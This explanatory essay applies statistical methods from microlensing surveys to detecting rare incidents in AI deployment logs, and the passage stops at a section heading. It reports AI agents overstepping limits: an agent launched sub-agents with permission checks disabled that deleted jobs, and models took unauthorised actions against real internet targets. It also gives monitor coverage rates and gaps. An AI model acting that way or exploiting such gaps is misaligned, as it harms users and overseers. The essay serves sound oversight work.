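# Finding rare serious failures in AI deployment logs: methods from microlensing surveys

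## What microlensing surveys and AI monitors each look for

Gravitational microlensing is the temporary brightening of a star when a massive object passes almost exactly in front of it. The nearer object, called the lens, may be a faint star, a planet or a black hole. Its gravity bends the light of the farther star, called the source, so that more of that light reaches Earth. The source brightens over days or weeks, then fades, and almost certainly never brightens this way again. Because the lens doesn't have to emit light, astronomers can use the effect to count objects they cannot see.

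Alignments this close are very rare. Einstein worked through the idea and saw "no great chance of observing this phenomenon" (quoted in Green, 2026, *Stellar microlensing surveys as a probe of Primordial Black Holes*). In 1986 the astronomer Bohdan Paczyński showed that monitoring millions of stars at once could make detection practical, and several teams have run such surveys since the early 1990s. In a star-rich field toward the bulge, the crowded central region of the Milky Way, roughly one star in 400,000 is undergoing a microlensing event at any moment.

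Companies that run AI systems have a similar search problem. They keep millions of records of what their models wrote and did, too many for people to read in full, and a few may show a system doing serious harm or helping someone else do it. Microlensing teams have spent three decades learning how to search large datasets for rare events, estimate what they missed, and calculate a rate from a few finds. There seems to be no published comparison of the two problems, so any parallel without a named source is an inference, and some of the parallels fail.

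### The shape of one event

A light curve is the record of one star's brightness over time. For most stars it is flat apart from noise, and that flat level is the baseline. A microlensing event lifts the curve above the baseline by a factor that depends only on how close the lens and the source appear on the sky:

A(u) = (u² + 2) / (u √(u² + 4))

Here A is the magnification and u is the separation between lens and source, in units of the Einstein radius. If the lens sat exactly in front of the source, the bent light would form a thin ring around the lens, and the Einstein radius is the radius of that ring. Heavier lenses have larger rings.

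At u = 1 the formula gives 3/√5, or 1.34, so the star looks 34% brighter than usual. According to Green, astronomers usually count an event when u is 1 or less. At u = 0.1 the star is about ten times its normal brightness. At u = 2 it is still 6% brighter than normal, so the cutoff at u = 1 is a convention rather than a physical boundary.

The lens drifts past in very nearly a straight line, so Pythagoras gives the separation at any time t:

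u(t) = √(u₀² + ((t − t₀)/tE)²)

Three numbers determine the magnification curve. The time of the peak is t₀. The impact parameter, u₀, is the smallest separation between the lens and the star, and it sets the height of the peak. The Einstein timescale, tE, is the time the lens takes to cross its Einstein radius relative to the star, and it sets how long the event lasts.

For example, OGLE, a survey run from Warsaw, lists an event that peaked on 17 February 2026 with an impact parameter of 0.129 and a timescale of about 86 days. For that impact parameter, the formula gives a peak magnification of 7.80, and OGLE lists 7.796. The star spent about 170 days inside the ring.

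The standard curve is symmetric in time and the same in every colour. Few other changes in a star's brightness look like that, which makes an automatic search possible. The timescale depends on the lens's mass, distance and speed together, so the mass cannot be determined from a single ordinary event. About 10% of events depart from the standard curve, for instance because the lens is a pair of stars, so a search that accepts only that curve will miss some real events.

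### Optical depth and event rate

"One star in 400,000" is an optical depth. *The Microlensing Event Rate and Optical Depth from MOA-II 9 year Survey* (Nunota, Sumi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the probability that a given star is inside some lens's Einstein ring at any given time. *Astrophysical Applications of Gravitational Microlensing* (2012) also describes it as the fraction of the sky covered by all the lenses' rings. Optical depth is therefore a prevalence at a given moment, while the event rate is the number of new events per star per year.

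The link between them is how long an event lasts. When the lens passes dead centre, the star stays inside the ring for 2tE. When it only grazes the ring, the star is inside for hardly any time. Averaged over all impact parameters from 0 to 1, the stay comes to (π/2)tE. The fraction of time a star spends inside a ring must equal the number of events per year times the average stay, so τ = Γ × (π/2)tE, where τ is the optical depth and Γ the event rate. Turned round:

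Γ = 2τ / (π tE)

Take τ = 2.5 in a million and a timescale of 25 days, which is 0.068 of a year. Then Γ = 5 in a million divided by 0.215, or about 23 events per million stars per year. So among a million stars an astronomer would find two or three events in progress tonight, and 23 new ones over the coming year. (Green measures the timescale across the whole diameter of the ring, so the same relation appears in her review with a 4 in place of the 2.)

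Real data support this. In one field of the MOA survey, Nunota and colleagues measured an optical depth of 2.56 in a million and a mean timescale of 25.35 days. From these values, the formula gives 23.5 events per million stars per year, compared with a measured 22.8. Most of the difference arises because they corrected for double lenses excluded from their search by raising the optical depth by 9% but the rate by only 6%.

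One in 400,000 is the same as 2.5 in a million, and it reflects measurements from the early 2000s. *Microlensing optical depth and event rate toward the Galactic bulge* (Mróz, Udalski and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier results of 2.43 in a million from MACHO, 2.59 from MOA and 2.55 from OGLE's second phase. The paper's own maps, built from 8,002 events in OGLE's fourth phase, are about 30% below the earlier estimates that used stars of all brightnesses, mainly because the team counted the monitored stars more carefully. MOA's nine-year result agrees with these maps, with an average over all fields of 1.61 in a million, or one star in 620,000. Individual fields range from one in 290,000 to one in 1.7 million. One in 400,000 is therefore a fair figure for a rich field but too high for the bulge as a whole.

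### The surveys

Two of the five main surveys, MACHO (1992–1999) and EROS (1990–2003), have ended. Both observed stars in the Magellanic Clouds, two small neighbouring galaxies, as well as toward the bulge, to test whether the Milky Way's dark matter consists of compact dark bodies. MACHO monitored more than 10 million stars in the larger Cloud.

OGLE started in 1992 with the same aim and is still running. It has covered about two billion stars over three decades, according to Iwanek's *The Variable Sky Through the OGLE Eye* (2025). The survey uses a 1.3-metre telescope at Las Campanas in Chile, and its Early Warning System announces around 2,000 events a year while they are under way, according to *A Search For Stellar-mass Black Holes Via Astrometric Microlensing II* (2026).

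MOA, mainly a Japanese and New Zealand collaboration, dates from the late 1990s and observes from Mount John in New Zealand. In 2024 Nunota and colleagues listed it with OGLE and KMTNet among the surveys then searching the bulge for events. Since 2025 MOA has published its alerts on a site shared with PRIME, a newer infrared survey in South Africa.

KMTNet, the Korean network, has three 1.6-metre telescopes in Chile, South Africa and Australia, so it is usually night at one of them. It monitors about 500 million stars a night, according to *LensNet* (Viaña, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Michael Albrow, a member of the team, put its total at about 25,000 events in a decade in *The KMTnet Microlensing Survey*, a talk for a February 2026 meeting. In March 2026, KMTNet found an event that OGLE and PRIME detected independently. Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced it to a star with two giant planets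 in *KMT-2026-BLG-0083L*. OGLE, MOA and KMTNet together have found about 40,000 events, according to *An HST Wide Field Survey of the Galactic Bulge* (2026).

### What an AI deployment log holds

A deployment log is a company's record of its AI system in real use rather than in tests. The simplest entry is a conversation, made up of the user's messages and the model's replies, usually with the time, account and model version.

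Agents leave longer records. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and acts through tool calls. These are structured requests for other software to do something, such as run a command, edit a file or send an email. The full record of an agent's run, called a trajectory, contains the task, the text the model produced, and every tool call with its result. A long coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls, and just one of them may cause the harm.

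A monitor is a classifier or language model that scores this activity for signs of trouble. A small classifier uses little enough compute to run on every record. A large language model uses more compute per record but can compare a tool call with the earlier instructions. Someone has to decide how high a record's score must be for it to become a candidate, meaning that it has passed the automatic checks and still awaits confirmation.

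AI monitors look for incidents, meaning serious harmful failures or misuses of a deployed system, of a kind defined before the search. Examples include an agent wiping a customer's live database that nobody asked it to touch, an agent finding a password and using it to enter a system outside its task, and a chatbot giving someone working help with a weapon. Wrong dates and clumsy refusals are also failures, but they are common enough that a team can measure them by reading a random sample.

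Reading a random sample of records stops working when incidents are rare. As an illustration, if incidents were as rare as lensed stars and turned up in one record in 400,000, someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen records would have about a 2.5% chance of finding even one.

The distinction between prevalence and rate also applies to logs. If a service has ten incidents a week and each ends within an hour, the chance that one is in progress at a random moment is at most about 6%. A misuse campaign that runs for six weeks is present at every check in that period. An audit of current activity will therefore find mostly long-lasting incidents, and its results are a poor guide to how often new incidents begin unless someone has also measured how long they last.

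AI incidents have no equivalent of the magnification formula A(u). The same command to delete a folder can be routine tidying in one trajectory and a disaster in another, sometimes because of what the user permitted forty steps earlier. An astronomer can fit a curve to a candidate event and measure how badly it fits, whereas a reviewer of AI logs works from a written definition that two careful reviewers may apply differently.

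### Precision, recall and false alarms

Describing either search requires terms for right and wrong results, and OGLE's field BLG660 provides real counts. Mróz and colleagues ran the first stage of their automatic search on this field, inspected every light curve it flagged, and compared the result with the events the Early Warning System had announced there.

| | Real event | Not a real event |
|---|---|---|
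| Flagged by the first stage | 138 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 9 known | all the other stars |

The 42 candidates that turned out not to be real events are false alarms. Precision, which astronomers call purity, is the share of flagged records that are real, here 138 out of 180, or 77%. Recall is the share of real events that a stage of the search flags, here 138 out of 147, or 94%. Accuracy is no use for rare events because, at a rate of one in 400,000, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.99975% of the time.

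The 94% is probably too high, because the 147 events exclude any faint ones that both searches missed. Three more of the Early Warning System's detections are missing because they came from a separate database that the new search did not examine. This is a gap in coverage, the share of all activity that a search examines, and better scoring would not have closed it. AI logs have such gaps wherever a company does not keep the records or does not run the monitor on them.

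The remaining cuts, which are fixed rules that a record must pass to stay in the search, left 94 of the 147 events, or 64%. That number is closer to what astronomers call detection efficiency, the share of real events that survive the whole search from raw data to final list. In exchange for the lost events, an estimated 99.5% of the events on the final list, across all the fields that went through this search, were real. This tradeoff works well for a team that wants to measure a rate, because it can correct for lost events once it knows what fraction it loses. It is much worse for a company looking for incidents, since each record the cuts remove may be a harm that nobody then investigates.

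## Defining the event and counting what is watched

Before a team sets a threshold for a monitor's score, it has to write down what counts as an event and how many things it is watching. A mistake in either changes the final rate, just as missed events do, and the team is unlikely to catch it in later stages of the search.

Even in microlensing, the definition of an event involves a choice. If astronomers counted events out to two Einstein radii instead of one, each lens would sweep a strip of sky twice as wide, so the event rate would double. Each lens would also cover four times the area, so the optical depth would quadruple. Both would rise without any change in the sky. Some light curves are doubtful under any definition. *Korea Microlensing Telescope Network Microlensing Events from 2015* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2017) lists 660 "clear" events and 182 "possible" ones. Including the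 possible events would raise the total by 28%.

AI companies have much more room to choose how they define the event. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines misalignment in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). It covers any computation inside the model that could plausibly influence the output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. The computation "need not be observable".

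That may describe the company's worries well, but nobody can apply it directly to a log. The separation between a lens and a star can't be observed directly either, but the magnification formula relates it to something observable. Anthropic has no such formula, so its monitors use a separate list of visible behaviours, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the task or interfering with the monitors themselves.

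How an event is defined can determine whether a search includes it. In one incident from the Risk Report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. On thezvi's reading, the definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so a search for misalignment would leave this case out, but a search for serious harmful failures would include it.

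### Severity, and who sets the levels

Most teams will want more than one level of severity, because a single threshold puts a lost afternoon's work and a lost hospital database on the same list, or leaves both off. The levels can be based on actual or potential harm. If someone deletes a folder and restores it from backup, the actual harm is minor, but the potential harm might have been grave. Either basis can work, but two reviewers who use different ones will get different counts from the same logs.

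The company that runs the system usually sets the severity levels to suit its own purposes. In thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of the catastrophic pathways in its threat model, such as sabotaged safety research or a model that escapes the company's control. That definition makes sense in a report on catastrophic risk, but a customer whose live database an agent has just wiped would define "severe" differently.

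Companies also have a reason to prefer low counts, and they can change their definitions. Anthropic recently changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company says its models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, and the threshold applies to what models can do rather than what appears in logs, but redefining an incident would shift a count just as easily. A team can guard against that by dating its definitions, involving someone outside the company in setting them, and recounting old records whenever the wording changes.

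### How miscounted stars inflated the optical depth

Astronomers had more trouble counting the stars they monitored than defining an event. They divide by that count to get an optical depth or an event rate, so counting only half the stars doubles the result.

Stars toward the bulge are hard to count because they are so crowded. The atmosphere blurs each one into a small disc, and several faint stars often lie inside the disc of a bright one. Astronomers call this blending. A catalogue made from the image may have one entry where there are five stars. If a lens passes in front of any of the five, the one catalogued star seems to brighten. The survey then counts the event, but its star count omits four of the stars that could have produced it.

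Blending also distorts measurements of the events. Suppose the lensed star supplies a fifth of the light in its disc and brightens tenfold. The total rises to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8, or 2.8 times its normal level. Someone who mistook this for a single star would infer an impact parameter of 0.38 instead of 0.10 and an Einstein timescale that is too short. Underestimating timescales, taken alone, lowers the estimated optical depth, so this error can partly offset the effect of undercounting stars.

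OGLE's first measurement, published in 1994, used nine events among about a million light curves. It gave an optical depth of 3.3 in a million, while theorists had expected between 0.4 and 1. Some of that discrepancy reflected the real structure of the galaxy. Most of the lenses turned out to lie in the bulge itself, and the results strengthened the case that the inner Milky Way has a bar of stars roughly along our line of sight. But models with a bar still predicted a lower optical depth than the surveys reported, and Mróz and colleagues attribute the errors in the early values especially to miscounted stars.

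The second phase of the MOA survey shows the effect of a wrong star count on its own. In 2013 the survey reported an optical depth of 1.87 in a million from 474 events. Three years later, Takahiro Sumi and Matthew Penny found that the star count was wrong because the team had scaled it from an incomplete list of red clump giants, a common type of bright star. The list was complete about 6 degrees from the plane of the Milky Way, but it held only 70% of the giants at 1.5 degrees, where crowding and dust are worse.

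The correction raised the number of monitored stars by 22%, from 90.4 million to 110.3 million. With the same 474 events, this lowered the optical depth by 18%, to 1.53 in a million. The error also varied across the map. Where the star list was only 70% complete, the published values were about 43% too high, so the map exaggerated how steeply the optical depth rises toward the Galactic plane.

In 2019, Penny and colleagues used these numbers to forecast how many events a planned NASA space telescope would find. They had to multiply their model's rates by 2.11 to match even the revised MOA results.

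For the OGLE-IV maps that came out about 30% lower, Mróz and colleagues estimated the number of source stars in three ways and checked the results against images from the Hubble Space Telescope, which orbits above the atmosphere and can separate many stars that merge in ground-based images. An earlier remedy was to measure the optical depth only from red clump giants, which are easier to count and are little affected by blending. An AI company could similarly start by computing a rate for one product whose logs it knows to be complete. This approach can still go wrong, since MOA's trouble began with an incomplete list of the supposedly easy stars.

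### Choosing a unit for AI logs

A star remains the same star for as long as the survey lasts. AI logs contain nothing so stable. A company can count turns (one message and the reply to it), whole conversations, trajectories, users, or tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes. The choice can reverse a comparison. Take an invented week in which a chat service and a coding agent have two incidents each:

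| Unit | Chat service | One incident per | Coding agent | One incident per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Conversations or trajectories | 1 million | 500,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Turns or agent steps | 5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Tokens | 2 billion | 1 billion | 10 billion | 5 billion |

The agent looks 40 times as dangerous as the chat service when failures are counted per user, half as dangerous per turn, and a fifth as dangerous per token. All three figures are correct. Someone deciding whether to give the agent a task needs the rate per trajectory, while the rate per user is more useful for estimating how many customers an incident will reach. A company that publishes only the rate per token has chosen the figure that makes its agent look safest.

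The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 distinct actions on their own against real targets on the internet, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer could count ten incidents (one per run), 19 (one per action), or just one, by treating the faulty set-up as the event and the runs as its consequences.

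A single conversation is often too small a unit for counting deliberate misuse. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a hacking campaign or a weapons project may never produce one request that looks harmful by itself. According to rud.is, the company says it caught several real attacks only by looking across many requests. A count by conversation would either miss such a campaign or count it dozens of times. One account over one month is probably a better unit, though it has its own form of blending, because a whole firm may share an account and a single attacker may open twenty.

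Agents that start other agents raise a similar problem. If the log has an entry for the main agent but none for its sub-agents, the company is missing trajectories, much as MOA was missing stars. In this case, though, the log may also leave out harm the sub-agents cause.

### Coverage is a separate number

A survey may still detect an event on an uncatalogued star, because the event makes a neighbouring star appear brighter, but it detects nothing in a part of the sky that nobody examines. This failure of coverage needs a different fix from a bad count or a weak monitor.

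KMTNet's original plan was to extract light curves only for stars in a catalogue that software made from the survey's own images. Kim and colleagues found that this catalogue had about one-fifth as many entries as there were stars that could produce usable events. They estimated that the shortfall would have cut the experiment's power by roughly a factor of three, and wrote new software.

Even then, the software never processed some patches of the images. When the team looked into 22 events that its 2015 search had missed, it found that three were in those patches. No change to the event-finding algorithm could have recovered those three, because they had no light curves for it to search.

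Anthropic monitors some kinds of its staff's AI traffic far more than others. One monitor covers 25% of the potentially consequential tool calls from the most common coding tools, 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and an inconsistent 0.02% of everything else. A second monitor covers all of the model's output from common agent software when the model used extended reasoning. rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all happened in the kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

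At 0.2% coverage, a flawless monitor would flag about two incidents in a thousand, whereas one that caught only half of the incidents it examined would flag 500 if it ran on everything. Improving the monitor therefore helps very little until coverage rises.

Repeated attempts make detection somewhat more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many would fall on a monitored surface, and that the company would then detect at least one. If sampling is random, three attempts at 25% coverage give a 58% chance that at least one enters the sample. At 0.2% coverage, it takes about 350 attempts to reach a 50% chance. In either case, the monitor must still recognise a sampled attempt.

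Low coverage does less damage when the sample is random and the company knows its size. At 0.2% coverage, each incident found then represents roughly 500, a crude but usable estimate. A company that doesn't know how much traffic went unwatched can't scale up its count this way. It can also underestimate the rate without noticing. If it finds its incidents in half its traffic but divides by all of it, it will report half the true rate.

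### The contractor traffic that nobody was checking

The largest published gap of this kind is also in Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, and it released the first models with this protection in May 2025. Until April 2026, it did not run the classifiers on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations, and the vendors that hired them, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them.

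The cause was a configuration flag intended only for internal use. According to The Next Web, it turned off blocking and also the logging of classifier flags. Anthropic would therefore have seen no alerts from this traffic, however many dangerous conversations it contained. The company published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. Anthropic now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

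Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent in the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning useful for either legitimate or harmful work.

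This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, and Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were short. But reading the flagged transcripts tests only the search's precision, not how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The red-teaming supplied conversations that people had meant to be harmful, and the share of them that the search flagged could give a rough estimate of its recall.

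Even here, the rate depends on the unit. The Next Web and rud.is report 133 million exchanges, while *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same events, calls them conversations. If they were conversations, 62 transcripts would be one in 2.1 million. If they were exchanges, and the average conversation had ten, the rate would be one conversation in 215,000. If each of the 62 transcripts came from a different person, the search flagged about one contractor in 800.

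Anthropic concluded that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". There was at least one such issue, in which filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of its training data had the wrong settings for several model generations before anyone noticed.

### A planted record in every source

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* proposes an easy check in which the team regularly feeds the filters a known violation to see whether they catch it. If the violation gets through a layer, the team should treat that layer as broken until someone repairs it. In the contractor case, one obviously prohibited test message on the feedback platform in May 2025 would have been neither blocked nor flagged, and an engineer could have started looking for the reason that day.

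For the test to work, the planted record has to enter where real users' messages enter, under the same settings, because a test fed straight to the classifier would have passed throughout those eleven months. Every source and every configuration needs its own planted record. The alarm must also go off when an expected flag doesn't arrive, because a monitor that has stopped working can't report the failure itself. The same post recommends keeping the activity log independent of the switch that controls blocking, so that turning off one leaves the other running. The team must also label its planted records so that they aren't counted as incidents.

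Catching an obvious planted violation shows that the monitor is reading the source, but it is weak evidence of recall on subtle violations. The test also can't cover a source that is missing from the list, as the feedback platforms were in February. To find missing sources, a company could compare the tokens its monitors received with the tokens its servers billed or generated, since even unmonitored exchanges use computing power.

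## Setting the first threshold

The first threshold determines which records become candidates. Setting it too low gives reviewers more false alarms than they can handle, and setting it too high excludes real events before anyone looks at them. OGLE and KMTNet have both published their thresholds and the number of objects that passed, so readers can work out the drawbacks of each choice.

### OGLE's first step

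Mróz and colleagues started with 353,789,948 objects in 112 fields. The standard software gives uncertainties that are too small, so before searching, they compared these with the actual scatter in the measured brightness of stars that don't vary and enlarged them, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Astronomers measure a brightening in units of σ, the typical size of the random scatter, so error bars that are too small exaggerate it. If the true scatter is 1.4 times the listed value, an apparent 3σ point is really a 2.1σ point, which noise produces about 12 times as often as a true 3σ point.

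To pass the first step, a light curve needed three or more consecutive points at least 3σ above the baseline. The team calculated the baseline from data outside a 720-day window centred on the bump, or a 360-day window if the record was shorter than six years. Outside the window, the curve had to be flat, with scatter not much larger than expected from the error bars. The extra light also had to come from within half an arcsecond of the star in at least three images, which removed passing asteroids.

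Finally, for the consecutive points above the 3σ line, the team divided each point's height above the baseline by its error bar and required the results to add up to at least 32. Three points at exactly 3σ give a total of about 9, so a three-point bump needed an average height of almost 11σ, while a ten-point bump could pass at 3.2σ per point.

| Stage | Objects left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
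| All objects | 353,789,948 | |
| Significant bump on a flat baseline | 23,618 | 1 in 15,000 |
| No repeats, tiny bumps or obvious camera faults | 18,397 | 78% |
| Good fit to the magnification curve, within set limits | 5,790 | 31% |

(The rest of the survey's 8,002 events came from nine fields that OGLE observed more often and searched separately.)

The first step eliminated nearly all of the light curves without fitting a microlensing curve. The summed significance was essential to this step. In pure noise, a point lands 3σ or more above the baseline 0.135% of the time, and three in a row do so about 2.5 times in a billion. With 1,000 points per light curve, that would still give roughly 870 chance triplets among 354 million stars, but practically none of them would reach a summed significance of 32.

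### KMTNet's 10,000 trials per star

For KMTNet's 2015 season, Kim and colleagues fitted preset bumps to every light curve. The bumps ranged in width from about half a day to 99 days, each a third wider than the one before. For each width, the program tried peak times spaced a third of a width apart, and for each peak time, two shapes, one for a near-perfect alignment and one for a distant pass. That made about 10,000 fits per star. Because the width, peak time and shape were fixed in advance, the program only had to solve for brightness levels, using one quick formula.

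It then compared each bump with a flat line. The usual measure of a bad fit is χ² (chi-squared), the sum of the squared distances between the data and the model, with each distance in units of its error bar. Δχ² is how much lower χ² is for the bump than for the flat line. Any star whose best trial had a Δχ² above 500 became a candidate.

Of 71,555,640 stars, 955,659 passed, or one in 75. Many were echoes, since a bright variable star can contaminate the measurements of dozens of catalogued neighbours. The program therefore grouped candidates that were close together on the sky and peaked at about the same time, which left 385,565 groups. After review, these came to 236,698 artefacts, 148,010 variable stars, 184 possible events and 673 clear ones. (Removing duplicates later brought the last two down to 182 and 660.)

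### Chance is the easy part

Running 10,000 trials on each star can produce many false alarms, because some bumps will fit the noise by luck. With its width, time and shape fixed, a bump has one more free number than a flat line, which is its height. If the noise is perfectly random (Gaussian), Δχ² is then the square of the bump's significance in σ, so a 3σ bump has a Δχ² of 9. At that threshold, an average star would pass 13 or 14 of its trials by luck.

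The whole search made about 7.2 × 10¹¹ trials. Multiplying this by the chance of an upward bump of a given size gives the number of lucky passes to expect:

| Δχ² threshold | Significance | Chance per trial | Lucky passes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3σ | 1.3 in 1,000 | 970 million |
| 25 | 5σ | 2.9 in 10 million | 205,000 |
| 50 | 7.1σ | 7.7 in 10 trillion | 0.55 |
| 500 | 22.4σ | about 10⁻¹¹⁰ | effectively none |

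So a threshold near 50 would have been enough. The trials overlap heavily, but that doesn't change the expected number of passes. Ten times as many trials would raise the safe threshold by only about 4.5.

KMTNet used a threshold ten times higher and still got 955,659 candidates, more than chance can explain. They came from variable stars and camera problems. For example, engineers changed the electronics of the Chilean camera twice that season, which put jumps into some light curves.

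Effects like these don't average out as data accumulate. Suppose a star's measured brightness drifts by a typical 1% over a season, and each measurement has an error of 3%. With 4,000 measurements, fitting a bump that happens to follow the drift can improve χ² by about 4,000 × (1/3)², or 440. That is nearly enough to pass KMTNet's threshold, even though the drift is too small to see in any single measurement.

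A small variation in brightness can also invalidate a sensitive comparison between models. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *KMT-2019-BLG-2073*, looked for signs of a host star beside a planet-sized lens. The data seemed to exclude one model with a host star, and most of the evidence came from the year before the event. But the models with and without the host differed by only 0.00007 magnitudes that year, and the roughly 6,000 measurements could not determine the baseline brightness to better than 0.0004 magnitudes. The source star had been about 0.01 magnitudes (about 1%) brighter than either model predicted, which inflated the difference in χ² by a factor of about 300. The team called the assumption of perfect Gaussian statistics "certainly not permissible for microlensing data".

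Assuming that false alarms are random is probably no safer for AI logs. A monitor may flag a toxicologist's question because it resembles the harmful requests the monitor is built to detect, and the next such question will resemble them too. Averaging ten scores of the same record reduces random variation but doesn't correct this error. A team therefore can't calculate a safe threshold from theory. It has to run the monitor on real, mostly harmless records and count the flags.

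### What the lowest-scoring candidates cost

Kim and colleagues also reported that 64% of the 385,565 groups had a Δχ² between 500 and 1,000, compared with only 6.2% of the 673 clear events.

| Δχ² | Groups to review | Clear events | Groups per clear event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | about 247,000 | about 42 | 5,900 |
| Above 1,000 | about 139,000 | about 631 | 220 |

At ten seconds per group, one person would need 685 hours to review the lower band, or more than 16 hours for each clear event. Starting at 1,000 would have avoided nearly two-thirds of the reviewing but missed one event in sixteen. That is a good trade-off for measuring a rate, but a company might well think it worth spending 16 hours to find one serious incident.

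Going below 500 would have gained much less, because lowering a threshold helps only if the next stage can identify the extra candidates. In the sample of missed OGLE events that the team re-examined, at least 11 had scored under 500, but the team thought only one, at 436, would have survived human review. The others were too faint or noisy for anyone to recognise.

*The KMTNet/K2-C9 (Kepler) Data Release* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) reports that for 2016 the team raised the threshold to 1,000 for about 95% of stars. The new threshold was probably looser for real events and stricter for camera faults, because the 2015 search had used only the telescope in Chile, whereas the new one fitted data from all three telescopes together. A real event brightens the star at every site, so its Δχ² adds up across sites, while a camera fault in Chile adds nothing at the other two. If the three sites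 had contributed equally, an event with a Δχ² of 500 in Chile alone would have scored 1,500 in the combined fit.

### Base rates

How much reviewing a threshold creates depends mostly on how rare the real events are. Let p be the share of records that contain an incident, r the monitor's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless records it flags. Then:

precision = p r / (p r + (1 − p) f)

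If one record in a million contains an incident, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will produce an average of 0.9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones per million records. Its precision is therefore about 0.09%, and a reviewer would read about 1,100 flagged records for each real incident found.

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate f tenfold instead would raise it to 0.9%, and for half of all flags to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million. Axelsson (1999) introduced this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded, contrary to earlier thinking, that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's quality while ignoring how rare break-ins are.

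A search with low precision can still succeed. KMTNet produced a good catalogue with a precision of 0.17% at the first threshold. But its team did the review once for a whole season, using displays that an operator could judge at a glance. A company with ten million records a day and the monitor above would face about 10,000 false alarms daily, and would match KMTNet's entire review load every 39 days. Reading a long trajectory also takes far more than ten seconds.

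### False-alarm rates in real use

Anthropic has published figures for the classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A version described in 2025 refused 0.38% of real queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction to 0.05% in a trial on live traffic in December 2025. These are flag rates, which include any real misuse, but if misuse is very rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms and the flag rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate. At one incident per million queries, a flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million and a precision of at most 0.2%.

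OpenAI's monitor for its own staff's coding agents raises far fewer alerts. Over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is roughly one alert for every 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, so the false-alarm rate must be lower, but the figures don't show by how much.

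These two rates use different units, and the many-trials problem applies here too. Suppose a monitor scores each tool call separately with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and a trajectory has 300 calls. If the errors were independent, 14% of harmless trajectories would contain at least one flag. Keeping the rate at 0.1% per trajectory would require about one false alarm per 300,000 calls. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower than 14%, but a low rate per call can still produce an unmanageable number of flagged trajectories.

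### A loose threshold, then a strict one

Anthropic's low final rate comes from using two thresholds. The first classifier scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier that uses more compute. The first uses very little compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Its threshold can be loose because a flag there only triggers another check. Cunningham and colleagues combine both scores for the final decision, which reduces the share of flagged exchanges from 5.5% to 0.05%.

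KMTNet arrived at much the same design. Partway through processing the 2017 data, the team lowered its first threshold from 1,000 to 400 and added a second fit that used the full magnification curve and had a threshold of 500. According to the 2020 paper, the change found weaker events and removed many more of the weak false candidates that people would otherwise have had to reject.

The second stage can also reject valuable events. In 2019 a candidate free-floating planet, one with no detectable star, scored above 2,000 on the first fit but failed the second. Its source was a giant star so large that the light curve departed from the standard shape. Another KMTNet search caught the event, and the team dropped the second test from its special search for lensed giants. An AI company could look for similar losses by reading a random sample of the records that score very high at the first stage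 but fail at the second.

### Setting the threshold on the right data

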